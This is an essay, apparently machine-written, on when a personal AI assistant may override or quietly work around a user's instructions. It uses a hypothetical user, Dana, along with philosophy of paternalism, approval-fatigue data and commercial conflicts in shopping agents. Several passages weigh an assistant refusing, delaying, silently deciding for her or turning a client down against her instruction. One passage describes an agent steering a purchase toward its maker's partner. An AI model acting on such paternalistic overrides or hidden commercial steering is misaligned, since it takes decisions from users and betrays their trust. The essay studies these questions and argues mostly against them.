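Telling Dana that she has made eight of the last ten hospital visits is a mild way of acting on an interest she hasn't mentioned. An assistant could go further with the same information and message her brother, or say no for her the next time her father needs a lift. Even if her time counts as a legitimate interest, that doesn't settle which of these actions the assistant may take.

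The table lists the possible responses in order of how far they intrude, using the hard version of her case.

| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Keeps the interest in mind | Spreads the other five calls over three evenings, since Dana left the times open |
| Mentions it | Books the Thursday call and reminds her of her promise to her father |
| Asks | Checks with her before it answers the Thursday client |
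| Sets a reversible default | Keeps Thursday free, tells her, and books the call if she says so |
| Delays | Waits until morning to book a call that she insisted on at midnight |
| Refuses | Tells her it won't book the call, so she has to do it herself |
| Acts against the request | Turns the client down although she told it to accept him |

This order assumes that the assistant is open about what it does. If it keeps Thursday free without telling Dana, it may intrude more than if it refused outright, because she could argue with a refusal or call the client herself.

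### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets three conditions for an act to be paternalistic. The act must interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, she must not have consented to it, and the only reason for it must be a belief that it will be good for her. Filling a gap, giving a reminder and asking a question hardly meet the first condition, because Dana still makes every decision she wanted to make. Someone who doesn't know about an act hasn't consented to it, so silently keeping Thursday free can be paternalistic even if Dana never objects. The third condition excludes anything the assistant does for her father's sake. Refusing to lie to him that she is ill protects him, and the assistant needs no theory of what is good for Dana to justify it.

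Mill argued in *On Liberty* that forcing a competent adult to do something can be justified only to prevent harm to others, never for her own good alone. He argued that people know their own circumstances best, and also that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) separates two objections along these lines: that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, and that it violates a right to autonomy whatever the results. Better assistants would weaken the first objection but not the second.

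Mill did allow a passer-by to pull back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Feinberg built on this example in *Harm to Self* (1986). His position, known as soft paternalism, allows people to interfere with a choice that may not be voluntary, for long enough to find out whether it is. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, they must let him, whereas a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

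According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepted harm to oneself as a reason for a criminal prohibition only when the conduct was less than substantially voluntary. The same test is useful for judging an assistant's actions, though they don't carry the force of criminal law. A soft paternalist would want the assistant to remind Dana or ask about the visit, because that would show whether Dana has forgotten it. An assistant can nearly always send a message, so it is rarely in the passer-by's position. It comes closest when it can't reach Dana and the client needs an answer within the hour. In that case, it can reasonably keep Thursday free.

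An assistant needs some reason to doubt a person's choice before delaying it. Dana's exhaustion at midnight is one, but Feinberg required a choice to be more fully voluntary when the danger was grave or hard to undo, and a work call isn't dangerous. The assistant can suggest waiting until morning, but it shouldn't insist. If she has read the reminder and still wants the call, refusing to book it or turning the client down for her own good would be hard paternalism.

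The American philosopher Sarah Conly defends the hard kind in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people make predictable errors in reasoning that information and gentle steering often fail to correct, and that the law should then stop them from defeating their own aims. She would ban cigarettes, for example. She sets four conditions for such a law:

1. The activity goes against people's own long-term aims.
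2. The law actually prevents it.
3. The benefits are greater than the costs.
4. No other measure would do the job more efficiently.

Even someone who agrees with Conly about cigarettes should hesitate to let an assistant refuse Dana's call. Conly wants to correct the means people choose, not their ends, so the assistant can't start from the view that fathers matter more than clients. If Dana's own aim is to be a good daughter, refusing may meet the first condition. But she can ring the client herself in a minute, so a refusal wouldn't prevent much, and a reminder would burden her less. The case for refusing would be stronger if reminders had failed and Dana had often said that late work was ruining her health. Even then, the assistant would be acting privately on what it had noticed about one woman, whereas legislators debate a ban in public, with evidence about millions of smokers.

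### A calculation for Thursday

Someone who cares only about consequences can put numbers on the choice. Suppose Dana made her promise three weeks ago, and her father may have released her from it by phone since then. Booking the call carries a loss of 10 if the promise still stands, leaving the evening free carries a loss of 2 if it doesn't, and asking her carries a loss of 0.5 either way. If p is the probability that the promise stands, the expected loss is 10p for booking, 2(1 − p) for leaving the evening free, and 0.5 for asking.

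| Probability that the promise stands | Book the call | Leave the evening free, silently | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 1.94 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Booking is best below 5%, asking is best between 5% and 75%, and silently leaving the evening free is best above 75%.

Defenders of autonomy reject that last result. Dana told the assistant to book six calls, and it would book five without telling her there was a decision to make. The calculation counts the effect on her evening but not the harm of taking the decision away from her. One fix is to include that harm. At 90%, asking becomes the best choice again if deciding for her without telling her counts as a harm greater than 0.3.

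*Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that Feinberg considered personal sovereignty all or nothing, so it doesn't matter how large the harm is or how little coercion would prevent it. If the decision is Dana's by right, the assistant should rule out silently making it for her before weighing harms and benefits. If taking over her decision is instead only a drawback to be weighed, the assistant may do so silently whenever the benefit is large enough.

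The disagreement matters less in practice if the assistant can also keep Thursday free and tell Dana so in one line. Reading the line is a loss of 0.1 for her, and if the promise has lapsed, she says so and loses only 0.3 instead of 2. At 90% the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.13, which is less than the loss from silence. At 70% it is 0.19, which is less than the loss from asking. So a default that she can see and reverse does better than either, as long as she reads the line before the client gives up on her. Silence has the lowest expected loss again only above about 94%, where the objection to it has to rest on Dana's right to decide.

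The calculation also assigns the same loss to every question, but people who get too many questions stop reading them. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a week of data from the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of the actions it took with other software, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched the requests off from the start. If each question counted as a loss of 0.5, a hundred of them would add up to a loss of 50 and, at that approval rate, lead to about three refusals. Each refusal would have to prevent a loss of about 17 to justify the questions, and on the figures above, Dana loses only 10 by missing the hospital visit.

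An approval rate of 97% may mean that Kiro was nearly always right, or that its users were no longer checking. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, argues that very high rates usually mean users have stopped checking. It recommends sorting actions by how much is at stake and whether the user can undo them. The agent would make small reversible changes without asking, list larger reversible ones in a digest, and interrupt the user only for serious actions that she can't undo. The post doesn't test this system, but the system is a sensible way to handle Dana's week. She can read about a call that moved from six to seven on Monday whenever she likes. She needs to hear about Thursday's visit in time to be there, because she can't undo her father hearing his results alone.

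### Asking in advance to be held to a plan

Dana could settle some of these questions beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a contractualist defence of paternalism, which holds that interference is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. For instance, people who know that they could become depressed might all accept brief interventions to prevent suicide. Dana's actual agreement would justify the assistant's action better than a guess about what she would accept.

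A pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow lets employees commit now to saving part of their future pay rises, which they find easier than giving up money they already receive. They can still leave the scheme. Odysseus went further when he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he ordered while the Sirens sang. A soft paternalist can approve of the crew's disobedience, because the orders he gave under the Sirens' spell weren't voluntary.

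Dana's case is a milder version of the same problem. On Sunday she set a rule against calls after nine, but on Wednesday she wants to take one at 9:30. The rule may be better evidence of what is good for her, but the assistant still has to decide which instruction to follow.

Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she might well feel that she had made the promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband couldn't release her from it. The husband has changed his mind about what matters, as Dana does between January and December, rather than being enchanted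 by a Siren.

An assistant has less reason than the wife to side with the earlier self. The wife made a solemn promise, and the peasants would lose the land if she broke it. Dana only gave her assistant an instruction, and American agency law normally lets people withdraw an agent's authority even if they agreed not to. Always siding with the earlier self would let a decision Dana made at 22 govern her life at 50, but always siding with the later self would prevent anyone from getting help with temptation, because the later self is the one who gives in.

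The purpose of the commitment is a better guide. Dana made her rule because she expected to give in to clients late at night, so the assistant can hold her to it at 9:30 on Wednesday. If she looks at her finances on Sunday afternoon and decides to work later, it should drop the rule. The assistant can separate these cases without judging her state of mind if changes to the rule take effect the next day, as the limits did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment on phone use. This delay would let Dana protect her Tuesdays in January and still end the arrangement in December with one night's notice.

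Even a short delay can be harmful. If the client is leaving the country on Thursday, the chance to take the call may be gone by the time the change takes effect. The assistant should warn Dana about this when she makes the rule and let her add exceptions.

Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. If Dana asks an assistant never to let her work on a Tuesday, whatever she says later, the stakes are far lower, but she would also be giving up some of that freedom. The assistant could offer to follow her request for three months and then ask her again.

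### When the company gains from the decision

An assistant that acts on unstated interests has to use discretion, and the company behind it may earn more from some of its choices than from others. Suppose Dana's assistant notices that she is exhausted and suggests a weekend at a hotel that pays the company a commission. She may really need the weekend, but she could not tell from the wording whether the assistant suggested it because she was tired or because of the commission.

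This worry already applies to Meta's Muse. In September 2026 Zuckerberg told developers that Meta would make money from Muse by taking a small fee from transactions, and Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora and Expedia have signed up. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) says he buys flights directly from airlines and wonders what an agent will do for him when Expedia is paying its maker. *Here be dragons* (Loosemore, 2026) puts the average purchase through Muse at $200. With a hypothetical fee of 3%, Meta would earn $6 from that purchase and nothing from advising the user to wait or to borrow the item from a friend.

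There is little evidence so far on whether Muse favours the companies that pay Meta. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a file of shopping instructions that Profound, a marketing software company, says it extracted from Muse. The first instruction is to save the shopper money, but Muse must also put well-known merchants in the top five places, discard anything priced far below the usual range, and by default check no more than three shops on the open web. Shoppers can pay inside the chat only for products in Meta's own catalogue.

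Profound also tried 50 shopping requests. Typically, Meta's catalogue supplied about 95% of the products that Muse considered but only two of the six it showed, which doesn't look like crude favouritism. The evidence is thin, though, because Profound used a single account, sells software for tracking how agents treat brands, and warns that the file may have changed. If the file is genuine, a shopper could miss a good, cheap product from a new company without knowing it.

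A company can also gain or lose from how much people use its agent. Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg wants to earn money from subscriptions as well as fees, which would give Meta a reason to make Muse hard to give up. But Loosemore points out that each user costs Meta a lot in computing, and a company that charges a flat fee saves money when its agent does less. If that company's agent told Dana to organise her own week, the aim might be to encourage her independence or to cut the company's costs.

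OpenAI relies heavily on user approval. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a payment system for its Dots AI agents that requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with something like a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Since December, users have also been able to watch, stop or redirect a Dot's work in an activity view (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

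One of OpenAI's examples shows how an agent can act on an unstated interest while leaving the decision to the user. A Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once she approves, starts a refund request.

Requiring strict approval may also be good business for now, because most consumers say they don't trust AI to spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). Steele reports that OpenAI intends to let users delegate more over time.

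Asking for Dana's approval protects her from a purchase she doesn't want, but not from a bad comparison she never sees. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The user could happily approve, since the price is within her limit and she doesn't know about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did the same would break the duty of loyalty.

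### Duties of loyalty

Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, treats loyalty as one of several problems that AI agents share with human ones, along with unequal information and wide discretion, and argues that the usual solutions have limits when the agent is a program. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose putting a legal duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. It would include at least four obligations:

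- Companies would disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence an agent's decisions.
- They would not let agents steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to something else.
- They would get her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

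They don't think disclosure is enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to choose. They also don't expect courts to find this duty in existing agency law. The law treats a program as a tool rather than an agent, and the company isn't the user's agent either, because she doesn't directly control what it does. Their proposal therefore needs legislation, which they would apply first to fields such as healthcare and finance.

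As of August 2026, the United States had no such law. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would bar agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user, was only a discussion draft. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing commercial ties. But its AI cases have mostly been about false advertising, and it is unclear how it will treat agents. Colorado replaced its broad AI law, before it took effect, with a narrower one focused on transparency.

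The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars designated large platforms from favouring their own products. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by intended use, and Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that this approach can miss an agent that quietly favours whatever earns its maker a commission.

Even a clear duty would be difficult to enforce. A user who overpaid by $25 would have to find out and then be willing to sue over that amount. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators involved, and would require companies to report incidents in which an agent caused financial damage or seriously departed from its instructions.

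A duty of loyalty would help with the commission on Dana's hotel, but it wouldn't settle whether she needs a weekend away. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to act in the user's best interests, which people who disagree about welfare will define differently. But Genasci Smith and colleagues also limit the duty to the task the user has delegated and restrict what companies may do with her data, and these limits are easier to apply. Dana's assistant may use the message to her father to find her free evenings, because she asked it to do that, but it shouldn't use the message to sell her a holiday. If she has agreed to unprompted suggestions, it can propose the weekend, tell her who would pay the company if she booked, and include a hotel that wouldn't pay the company.
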